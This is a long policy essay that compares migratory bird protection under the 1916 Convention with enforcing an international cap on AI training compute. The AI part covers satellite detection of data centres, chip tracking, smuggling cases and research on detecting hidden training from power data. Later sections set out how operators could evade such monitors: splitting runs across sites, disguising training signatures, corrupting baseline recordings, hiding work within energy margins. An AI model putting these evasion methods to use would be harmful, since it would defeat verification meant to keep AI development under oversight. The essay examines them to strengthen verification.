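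The dispute over northern pintails is about how far to trust a model. In 2023 the Mississippi Flyway's biologists opposed a limit of three birds a day because the population was close to its record low. In 2025 the agency adopted a new pintail model and recommended that limit. The 2026 count was 2.0 million, 48 percent below the long-term average. The looser limit does little harm if hunting takes too small a share of pintails to affect their numbers much, but its supporters are relying on a model they have only just started to use.

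Since 2013, Canada and the United States have had a joint strategy for American black ducks meant to divide the allowable harvest equally, a kind of agreement that the 1916 Convention left out. An unexpected problem soon arose because fewer Canadians were hunting. Canada's kill stayed below its share even under loose rules, so the formula tightened the American rules to keep the two in balance, in effect limiting whichever country wanted to hunt more. The governments changed the strategy so that the equal split now applies only when Canada's own recommended season is moderate or restrictive.

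### Which birds recovered

Wood ducks were in serious decline by 1916, and American hunters could not legally shoot one from 1918 until 1941. There are no good counts from those years, but today wood ducks are among the three duck species American hunters shoot most. Roadside counts in the eastern half of the country rose by an average of 0.67 percent a year from 1966 to 2025, or roughly half in total. The counts have fallen slightly over the past ten years, but by too little to rule out chance. The hunting closure gave the birds time to recover, but they also needed old trees with holes to nest in. Forests grew back on abandoned farms, beavers returned and made new ponds, and volunteers put up thousands of nest boxes.

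Plume hunters had destroyed most of the big egret colonies by 1900. The Convention banned hunting herons and egrets all year, and both the great and the snowy egret are common again, but their recovery began before the treaty. In Louisiana, Edward McIlhenny raised eight young snowy egrets in the 1890s and released them in the autumn. They came back to nest, and by 1911 his refuge reportedly held about 100,000 egrets. New York banned the sale of many wild birds' feathers in 1910, and Congress banned imports of wild bird plumes in 1913. Smaller hats and short hair in the 1920s then removed much of the remaining demand.

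Cranes breed slowly, and a pair of sandhill cranes rarely raises more than one chick a year. The Convention's ten-year closure therefore mattered more to cranes than to ducks, and American officials kept the crane season closed until 1961. Raftovich and colleagues estimate that about 33,800 hunters shot 75,500 sandhill cranes in 2025–26. Only a large population of such slow breeders could support a kill of that size.

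The whooping crane had the same protection but nearly died out, with only about twenty left in the wild by 1941. The species had lost much of its marshland, and so few birds remained that each death mattered. Decades of captive breeding and protection of its winter habitat have since brought the main wild flock to more than 500.

In the early 1930s, biologists knew of fewer than 70 trumpeter swans in the United States outside Alaska. In 1935 the government created a refuge for them at Red Rock Lakes in Montana, and biologists later moved swans from there to other states. Aerial surveys in the 1950s also found a much larger population in Alaska that nobody had counted. By 2015 there were about 63,000 trumpeter swans in North America. The closure protected them from legal hunting, but much of their recovery in places where they had died out was due to the refuge and the transfers.

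People thought the giant Canada goose was extinct until 1962, when the biologist Harold Hanson recognized a flock wintering in Rochester, Minnesota. State agencies then bred and released the birds. Dooley and colleagues put the population in the Mississippi Flyway at 1.35 million in 2026, with another million resident Canada geese of mixed origin in the Atlantic states. Mown parks and golf courses suit them so well that many towns now treat them as pests. Limits on hunting helped the released birds survive, but the geese live in most of these places only because people put them there.

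Waste grain on farms gave snow geese far more food in winter, and they became so abundant that they were stripping the vegetation from parts of the Arctic where they nest. In 1999 the United States let hunters shoot them in spring without a bag limit, relying on the Convention's article on birds that cause serious damage. Although the negotiators in 1916 were concerned with declining bird populations, the treaty was flexible enough to allow more hunting of an overabundant species. The main population had about 7.2 million adults in 2024, down from 8.4 million the year before, and has been falling by about 8 percent a year for a decade.

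### Birds that protection did not save

Eskimo curlews once migrated in enormous flocks between the Arctic and South America. Hunters had reduced them to a remnant by 1900, and the Convention's ban on shooting curlews came too late. The last confirmed birds were one photographed in Texas in 1962 and one shot in Barbados in 1963. The Convention did not apply in Barbados, then a British colony, because Britain had signed only for Canada. By then farmers had also ploughed most of the prairie where the curlews fed in spring, and a grasshopper the birds ate there had died out.

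Other shorebirds are still in trouble. Shorebirds, grassland birds and birds of dry country have on average lost between a third and a half of their numbers, according to All About Birds, a publication of the Cornell Lab of Ornithology. The *State of the Birds Report* (2025), an assessment by scientists from American bird conservation groups, lists 229 of 718 species as being of high or moderate concern, including 112 that have lost more than half their population in fifty years, according to CBS News' *About a third of bird species in U.S. need conservation help*. Most of these birds have had treaty protection throughout that time.

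Ducks have done better, increasing by 24 percent since 1970 according to All About Birds' *Incorporating eBird Trends into State of the Birds 2025*. Over the past decade, however, duck numbers on the northern prairies have fallen to 10 percent below their long-term average. One scientist suggested drought as a possible cause of the recent losses in Scientific American. The 2026 survey shows that the average for all ducks also hides large differences between species.

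| Duck | Number in spring 2026 | Difference from the 1955–2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| Northern pintail | 2.0 million | −48% |
| Mallard | 5.9 million | −26% |
| Blue-winged teal | 4.0 million | −22% |
| Scaup (two species) | 4.2 million | −15% |
| Gadwall | 2.4 million | +13% |
| Northern shoveler | 3.3 million | +24% |
| Redhead | 0.9 million | +26% |
| Canvasback | 0.8 million | +32% |

The canvasback, which once brought market hunters their highest prices, is now furthest above its average.

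### Drought, refuges and the duck stamp

Duck numbers collapsed in the early 1930s, when the Convention had been in force for well over a decade. Drought had dried up the prairie ponds where many ducks nest, and farmers had already drained many others. Officials cut the season to a month, but hunting limits could not restore the ponds. Ducks recovered when the rains returned later in the decade, while seasons were still short and the government was creating refuges. Because no survey was running yet, nobody can say how much each of these contributed.

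The 2026 survey is a better test, because hunting and habitat would produce different regional patterns. Hunters further south shoot ducks from many breeding areas, so overhunting should reduce numbers in most of those areas. Instead, mallards were 51 percent below average in southern Manitoba and 44 percent below in the eastern Dakotas, but 22 percent above in the region from central Alberta to the Northwest Territories. Pintails were 83 percent below average in southern Alberta but twice their average in that northern region. After years of dry weather, large areas of southern Manitoba and southern Alberta were still in poor condition.

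The map exaggerates the effect, since ducks that find the prairies dry often fly on and settle further north. Biologists therefore consider how far north pintails have settled when they set hunting limits for them. But moving north does not explain why pintails have declined by half overall while gadwalls have increased. In most of the country, hunters may shoot up to six gadwalls a day but only up to three pintails, so looser limits cannot be why pintails have done worse. Pintails often nest in crop stubble, where farm machinery destroys many of their eggs.

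In a recent outlook, Ducks Unlimited reported biologists' view that water on the prairies affects duck numbers far more than hunting does at current levels. That conclusion suits the group, which raises money for wetlands and represents many hunters. The survey results still support it, but only for current levels of hunting. Hunters now kill about one adult male mallard in nine, and the effects of that harvest are little guide to those of a year-round trade in which one man could sell 10,000 birds in a season.

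Money for habitat came mostly from hunters. Congress authorized a system of bird refuges in 1929 but provided no reliable way to pay for it until 1934, when it created the duck stamp, priced at one dollar. The stamp now costs $25, and sales have raised more than $1.3 billion and helped to protect about six million acres. The North American Wetlands Conservation Act of 1989 pays for wetlands in Canada, Mexico and the United States. All About Birds links the long-term rise in ducks to these two programmes.

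Shorebirds have done much worse than ducks since 1970, though the Convention covers both groups. Hunters still kill about 15 million ducks a year in the United States, while most shorebirds have been off limits for about a century, which suggests that legal hunting was not the main influence. Hunters paid for the ducks' marshes, but shorebirds also depend on beaches and mudflats along routes that run as far as southern South America, where neither the stamp money nor the Convention reaches. In September 2011, hunters on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe shot two whimbrels, a kind of curlew, that American biologists had been tracking by satellite.

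### Comparing protected and unprotected birds

It is hard to measure the treaty's effect by comparing birds on its list with hawks and owls, which the governments left off and people went on shooting legally in many states for decades. Hawks and owls gained federal protection in 1972, when the United States and Mexico extended their own bird treaty to cover them, but the United States banned most uses of the pesticide DDT in the same year. DDT had been making the eggshells of eagles, ospreys and falcons too thin to survive, and these birds began to recover soon after the ban. The ban probably did more for their recovery than the new legal protection.

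The wild turkey is another possible comparison, since it does not migrate and the Convention never covered it. By the 1930s there were at most a few hundred thousand left, and today there are several million. States banned the sale of turkeys, limited hunting, and released trapped wild birds where the species had disappeared, while forests grew back. A bird that stayed in one state could evidently recover from market hunting without a treaty. The treaty may still have been necessary for ducks and cranes, because the states had failed to protect birds that migrated across their borders.

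A fair comparison is also hard to choose because the negotiators gave the longest closures to birds that were already in danger, such as wood ducks, swans, cranes and curlews. Some species in that condition will die out whatever anyone does, while others will increase as soon as the killing stops. The closures therefore appear to have failed if one considers only the Eskimo curlew, but to have succeeded if one considers only the sandhill crane.

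### How much credit the treaty deserves

Without the Convention, the United States would still have had state game laws, the Lacey Act and a growing conservation movement, but probably not an enforceable federal hunting season, because two courts had already struck down the 1913 act. Lawyer attributed an increase in waterfowl to the end of spring shooting. A duck shot in April has already survived the winter and is about to breed, so it is a much greater loss to the population than one shot in October. We can most safely credit the treaty with making the end of spring shooting permanent in both countries.

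The treaty deserves much of the credit for the recovery of sandhill cranes and wood ducks, because long closures stopped legal hunting of them in both countries for decades. It deserves less for trumpeter swans, which also needed refuges and relocation, and for egrets, which were already benefiting from guarded colonies, state laws and changing fashion. It contributed little to the return of giant Canada geese to the places where most of them now live. Wetland protection is the more direct cause of the rise in duck numbers since 1970.

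The treaty indirectly helped bring about bird surveys. Because the Supreme Court upheld the 1918 Act, one national agency could set seasons along an entire flyway within the United States. That agency therefore had a reason to count the birds, and its Canadian counterpart needed the same information. The surveys began only in the 1950s, after a collapse in duck numbers that officials could neither measure nor stop by shortening the season.

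## What outsiders can observe of AI chips and data centres

AI chips are harder to count than ducks, because chips sit inside buildings while ducks spend the spring on open ponds where biologists can see them. Governments enforcing a compute cap would need to know where nearly all the chips were. Researchers already try to count chips and data centres from public sources, and the United States has tried for four years to keep the best chips out of China. Both efforts give some idea of how well governments could track chips.

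### Three tasks for enforcement

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under the agreement's control. Governments therefore have to keep monitored chips within the rules, track new chips from the factory to a monitored facility, and find existing chips that nobody has declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring known data centres and new chips to remain manageable even if the agreement sets a very low compute threshold. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips in a known building are doing, they can cut the power. New chips come from a handful of factories, which governments could monitor or, at worst, close. Finding hidden chips becomes much harder as the threshold falls, because a smaller cluster is enough for a violation and is easier to mistake for something else. They therefore expect this task to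 fail first. Yet the eight proposals they compare focus more on monitoring known facilities than on finding hidden ones.

The ranking considers only technical feasibility, leaving out law, cost, sovereignty and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A government could defeat the monitoring of known sites by refusing to admit inspectors, long before anyone had to search for secret ones.

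### How many chips researchers can account for

Koopmanschap and Barten take their counts from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that estimates chip sales from company accounts and other sources. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

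Outsiders may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located sites holding only 15 percent of the chips. That figure is out of date and probably comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered just 13 sites, all in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 the database covered 86 sites with 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the share at 46 percent on December 3, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The rapid rise suggests that the old figure was low mostly because nobody had searched much.

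The ownership figures also have gaps. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, regardless of who uses them. Its estimate for China leaves out smuggled chips, which are probably in the world total under another owner because someone bought them legally before they were smuggled.

A government that wanted to cheat would be harder to investigate than the companies in these databases. Epoch AI finds many sites because developers announce them, apply for building permits and publicise how many chips they have installed. But intelligence agencies have informants and intercepted messages as well as satellites, and a treaty would require its members to declare their chips at the start.

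### How small a data centre satellites can reveal

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually visible from above. Analysts at Epoch AI look for cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. They use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much power the chips use. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. But when the analysts mistook one type of cooler for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

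Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs cooling towers or other large coolers, which look out of place beside a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

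The 10-megawatt limit is based on one analysis, which tested software for recognizing data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The largest of those four used 3.2 megawatts, so the test provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10. Amazon's standard data centre is an exception above the limit, because it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

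Electricity records could help outsiders find AI data centres, since AI chips draw power day and night while most businesses use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters and cold stores also draw power day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the power draw of a cluster of 100 H100s. Inspectors looking for one illegal cluster of that size would have to rule out thousands of legitimate sites. An owner could also stay out of the records by generating electricity on site, and a foreign government might not share its utilities' records.

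All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger size would be hard to hide.

### How long a hidden cluster would need

Whether a cluster of a given size matters depends on how quickly it could break the cap. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, and a reasonable assumption is that a training run achieves half of that. A thousand H100s would then perform

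1,000 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 5 × 10^17 FLOP per second,

and would reach 10^24 FLOP after two million seconds, or about 23 days. The table applies the same calculation to other clusters and to two proposed caps, 10^24 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues and 10^27 in Aguirre's plan.

| H100s | Approximate power | Cooling visible outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
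| 16 | 0.016 MW | Nothing distinctive | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioners | 7.6 months | 630 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | 23 days | 63 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 2.3 days | 6.3 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | 5.6 hours | 7.6 months |

Sixteen chips could finish in two years instead of four if they ran at their full rated speed. Developers can also roughly halve all these times by training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. Epoch AI believes most frontier developers already do this.

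Outsiders could police a cap of 10^27 FLOP much more easily than one of 10^24. A cluster just small enough to escape satellite detection would take about six years to exceed the higher cap, but only a weekend to exceed the lower one. Even a cluster a tenth of that size could exceed the lower cap in less than a month. A small breach of a low cap would be less dangerous but much harder to detect. Ten thousand hidden H100s could match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 in a week, but would need nearly eight months for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

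A cheater could also split one training run among several buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. They expect a government trying to evade a ban to consider this, even if developers would otherwise prefer one large site. This is one reason they recommend tracking chips and their supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres.

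### Choke points in the chip trade

Tracking chips is plausible because few companies can make them. Besides ASML's machines and TSMC's factories, the best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins the memory to the processor. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and memory, rather than the processors, limited the production of AI chips in 2025. Officials could therefore compare a factory's declared output with the memory it received.

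Under the system that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, officials would follow each chip through manufacture, testing and packaging until a company installed it in a monitored facility. They would normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the agreement and stop production at factories they could not track. A secret factory for frontier chips isn't feasible today because such factories are so large and complex.

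Scher and Thiergart suggest two ways to check that chips stay where their owners declared them. Inspectors could count them and install cameras, which would work immediately but requires access. Alternatively, servers around the world could send messages to the chips and use the reply times to limit how far away they could be. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds can be no more than about 500 kilometres away by cable, because the signal has to travel there and back. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key. If somebody extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place, so this method needs better security than most chips have now.

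Anyone with a gun could supply ducks, and the trade narrowed only when it reached dealers, railways and expensive hotels, whereas AI chips come from a few factories and then spread out through server makers, resellers and cloud companies. The chip trade is easier to control in one respect, because a smuggler who loses access to TSMC's chips cannot make his own. When the big hotels stopped buying wild ducks, hunters could sell to nightclubs instead.

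Controls on chip factories are also weaker because a chip may change hands several times after it leaves the factory. The dealers and hotels were near the end of the duck trade, so prosecuting them removed much of the reason to shoot the birds. Hotels and railways also had other business to lose, as ASML and TSMC do, but a shell company that buys servers for resale may have almost nothing to lose.

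Millions of chips would also already be in use when tracking began. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grew at that rate, new chips would account for 60 percent of it a year after tracking began and 84 percent after two years. But a cap would probably slow that growth by reducing sales. And if a thousand older chips are enough to break the cap, they could still be used to do so even when older chips make up only a small share of the world's capacity.

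### Four years of export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The results are the best evidence on whether the choke points work, but export controls differ from a treaty because China hasn't agreed to the limits. Selling a smuggled chip is legal there, so the United States is in the position of a state that banned the sale of ducks while its neighbour still allowed it.

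Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the AI computing power there. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first takes the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted or went missing, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its median is 530,000. The second multiplies the number of grey-market dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, and adds an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers. Its median is 700,000.

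The two results are close, but the first depends on a guess about how much smuggling investigators detect. Epoch AI used a range of 10 to 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Stefano also had to guess what share of the illegal duck trade he had seen. CNAS, a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk published similar estimates, but these are not independent confirmation because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's estimate and Epoch AI adapted part of CNAS's method.

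Smuggled chips made up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. Duck populations could have withstood an illegal kill of that proportion, but even a tiny fraction of the smuggled chips would be enough to exceed a low compute cap. One dealer told *The New York Times* about an order for 2,000 chips. If they were H100s, a training run using them could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than 12 days.

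In the largest case, US prosecutors allege that people at Super Micro Computer diverted $2.5 billion worth of its servers with Nvidia chips to a company that sent most of them to China. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, was arrested on March 19, 2026, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. He has pleaded not guilty.

According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers during a check in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the team saw dummy units because the real servers had already gone to China. They also describe a recording from that December in which a broker, Willy Sun, and others used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers just before a government inspection. Sun pleaded guilty to four charges in November 2026. Serial-number stickers are therefore weak evidence of what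 a data centre holds. To verify it, inspectors would need to switch the machines on and check the identity of the chips inside.

Smaller cases would also matter under a low cap. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over 130 servers containing B300s, one of Nvidia's newer chips. The prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers reached China. If each held the usual eight chips, those 592 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in 39 days even at the slower speed of an H100.

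Comparing a manufacturer's sales records with the chips on site can reveal that some are missing. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That doesn't prove the other 50,000 went to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. It also searched trade records and identified 50 shipments of restricted chips to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. They were worth $13.4 million, far less than the $2.5 billion alleged in the Super Micro case, so customs records alone are a poor way to measure smuggling.

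If China joined a treaty, smugglers would lose one large advantage they now have. Reporters could find dozens of dealers because they advertised openly, and Chinese police could find them too. But police would be unlikely to stop purchases by their own government. In October 2026 the FBI alleged that Greg Lui, a California businessman, had sold the Chinese government hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of AI technology. The US Department of Justice, in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), accuses him of using false paperwork and shipping through third countries.

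### Chips made in China

China also makes its own AI chips, mostly designed by Huawei, but it is short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia also gets more computing power from each gigabyte, nearly three times as much in 2026 and a projected nine times in 2028. Together these figures imply that Nvidia's output of computing power is about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and will be about 100 times in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* likewise argues that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much as Nvidia.

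Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows both the limits of Chinese production and how much outsiders can learn about a foreign site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has 170 megawatts of computing equipment, with computing power equal to that of 81,000 H100s. Analysts followed its construction from cleared land in October 2023. In March 2026 they judged that one building wasn't yet at full capacity because a crane still stood over it and no water vapour was rising from its cooling towers. By May the building was complete, and satellite images showed cars parked outside and coloured streaks from spinning fans, so the analysts counted it as operating.

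Images cannot show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI inferred the chip models from what Huawei had available. It also assumed that about 76 percent of the racks were in use, based on a report about the wider area. In November, it estimated Horinger's computing power at 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI now estimates that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, which would reduce the proportion to about 5.5 percent.

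Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger Chinese site than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, with the equivalent of 123,000 H100s. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may use it. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a third site, depending on how many Huawei can make. DeepSeek intends to use them to answer users' requests and has no current plans to train models on them. A satellite image would not show whether those plans had changed.

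These sites are small compared with the biggest American ones, but they could quickly reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Horinger's chips could do so in about seven hours if they achieved half their rated speed. Controls on ASML, TSMC and the three foreign memory makers can limit how quickly China builds more such sites, but they cannot make China comply with a low cap. Monitors would need access to Chinese data centres and chip factories, which would require China's consent.

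### Migrating birds and rented chips

Unlike migratory ducks, chips stay where their owners put them, so a government can regulate the data centres on its territory all year without a neighbour's help. It would still need a treaty, because developers elsewhere could keep building more powerful models.

The United States and Chinese governments could together cover most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. The remaining 18 percent is far more than a cheater would need. Some of it is in Malaysia, where Epoch AI lists two large data centres.

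Unlike a hunter, who had to be where the birds were, a developer can train a model on chips in another country. American rules generally let Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, subject to restrictions on how they use it and checks against sanctions lists. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that the rules do not cap how much each customer can rent, even of Nvidia's best chips, and that cloud companies do not publish how much Chinese customers use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs to require these companies to identify their customers.

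Chip rental is a serious weakness in export controls because it lets a customer use a chip without moving it. It would be less of a problem for a compute cap, which would apply to the training run regardless of the customer's nationality. If the host country belonged to the treaty, monitors at the data centre could stop the run. But a customer might split a run among several rental companies, none of which would see a run large enough to report. Monitors would have to combine the companies' records to detect the full run.

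Wardens could also rely on ducks to return to the same marshes each October whatever the hunting laws were, whereas chip smugglers choose routes in response to the rules. According to EconoTimes, the US Commerce Department announced on November 16, 2026 that advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Ten days later, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) described a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies based in the United States, some of which had leased or sold advanced AI chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. If officials apply the exemption without checking who owns the buyer, companies like these could keep sending chips there without a licence.

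## Technical studies of verifying training runs and of compute as a measure

Monitors need to know what chips are doing as well as where they are. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can run models for customers all year without breaking a compute cap, or it can train a model past the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days. During 2026, researchers tested several ways to tell these uses apart, mostly on a single chip or in simulation. The results are encouraging for recognizing training runs, but much less so for counting FLOP. Even with an exact count, the same 10^24 FLOP would produce a more capable model each year as algorithms improve.

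### Accounting for chip-hours

Verifiers at a known data centre have to confirm that the declared work took place as described and that the chips did nothing else. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to do both, called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what every chip did, and verifiers check parts of it. The operator then has to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

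The number of chip-hours that can safely go unexplained depends on the cap. An H100 at half its rated speed performs 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 556,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and verifiers would have to account for more than 92 percent of them to rule out such a run within the month. If 1 percent went unexplained every month, the operator could finish the run in about eight months using only those hours. Under Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP, the same site would need more than six years to reach the cap even if nobody checked it.

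Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept network traffic, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are national intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. But they consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Three thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, twelve times the draft treaty's ceiling. They expect operators to be able to get around the technical layers until research on them has advanced a lot.

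### Inspectors and insiders

The three layers that depend on people need no new technology. Baker and colleagues rate their effectiveness as unclear because it depends on how many people a violation requires and how loyal they are. Federal agents infiltrated the duck trade by posing as customers, because poachers needed buyers. But a secret training project has nothing to sell until the model is finished, and its managers can choose whom to involve.

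Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. At the extreme, inspectors can make sure that a data centre is switched off. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Better verification tools would let them reopen, so the main value of these tools may be to lower the economic cost of an agreement by letting companies go on serving customers while it was in force.

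### Recognizing training from power use

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, exchange their results and start again. Power use rises and falls with this cycle, about once a second. It is much less regular during inference, when chips answer users' requests.

Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing into one H200, a chip closely related to the H100, as it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) instead uses nine counters built into Nvidia's chips, though the operator controls that hardware. Reading the counters once a second doesn't slow the chip, whereas an alternative method adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time.

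Both methods need examples of training to learn from. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoided this need by recording only permitted work and flagging anything that looked different. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, proposed metering the whole facility instead of the chip. A facility meter would be easier to install, but they tested the idea on simulated data.

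| What the meter or counter reads | Tested on | Undisguised training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current into a chip | One H200 | 97% of all recordings classified correctly | 48–88% detected in the hardest cases, at least 98% with a second test |
| Counters inside the chip | Nine types of chip | 98% classified correctly | As low as 43% in the hardest cases |
| Current, compared with recordings of permitted work | One H200 | At least 99.9% of five-second periods flagged | All 188 hidden episodes detected |
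| Power of a whole facility | Simulation | At least 96% of five-minute periods flagged | 27% of periods in the hardest case, 87% of runs after a day |

Kimpson's monitor usually raised the alarm within seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could look for simultaneous alarms from many chips, but Kimpson tested only one chip, running a very small model.

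The monitor also depends on accurate recordings of the permitted work. If a recording leaves something out, constant false alarms reveal the mistake. But if an operator has corrupted the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Running known training as a test exposes only some of these failures.

At the facility level, combining readings over time makes up for much of what a single reading misses. For each five-minute period, Kimpson and colleagues calculate p, the chance that permitted work would produce a reading at least as suspicious as the one observed, and multiply a running score by 1/(2√p). A reading with a p of 0.01 multiplies the score by 5, and one with a p of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. The alarm sounds when the score passes 1,000, so five readings in a row with a p of 0.01 are enough to trigger it.

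In the hardest case, 13 percent of runs still escaped detection after a day, and nearly all of those would have escaped this test however long it continued. But a developer disguising a run needed 93 percent more computation to get an equally good model, so a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve only what an undisguised run could with about 5.2 × 10^23. The 93 percent figure comes from experiments on a model with 30 million parameters and may differ for large models.

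The draft treaty poses a harder problem because it would allow some training. The facility meter detects the rhythm of a run, but a permitted run of 10^23 FLOP can have the same rhythm as a forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP, so inspectors would also need to know how much computation took place.

### Estimating the amount of computation from power

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter should give a rough estimate of how many operations a chip has performed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the accuracy of this estimate on Nvidia's A100, an older chip. A trillion ordinary operations used between 1.10 and 2.19 joules, depending largely on the numbers being multiplied, while the least energy-intensive operations used only 0.51 joules per trillion. If an inspector allows 2.19 joules for every trillion ordinary operations, up to 1.09 joules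 could therefore go to other work, enough for about two trillion of those low-energy operations. The chips' limited time reduces the number of operations that could be hidden this way, but uncertainty about their idle power use increases it.

The next table shows the largest amount of hidden work that inspectors could not rule out, as a share of the chips' full-speed capacity. Each row adds to what the inspectors know or assume in the row above. The last column applies these shares to 10,000 H100s, though the measurements come from A100s.

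| What inspectors know or assume | Hidden work they cannot rule out | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Total power, and the number format of the declared work | 116% | 1 day |
| Energy used by the declared work, measured by rerunning it | 34% | 3.4 days |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as parts of a real language model | 7.1% | 16 days |
| A narrower range for idle power | 5.9% | 20 days |

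The first share exceeds 100 percent because chips can work faster in some number formats than in the declared one. The shares are worst cases that a real operator might not achieve, but in a demonstration Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41 percent of capacity. The lower rows also require inspectors to know the chips' actual clock speeds, which no deployable method can yet determine. Without that information, rerunning the declared work reduces the first share only to about 100 percent.

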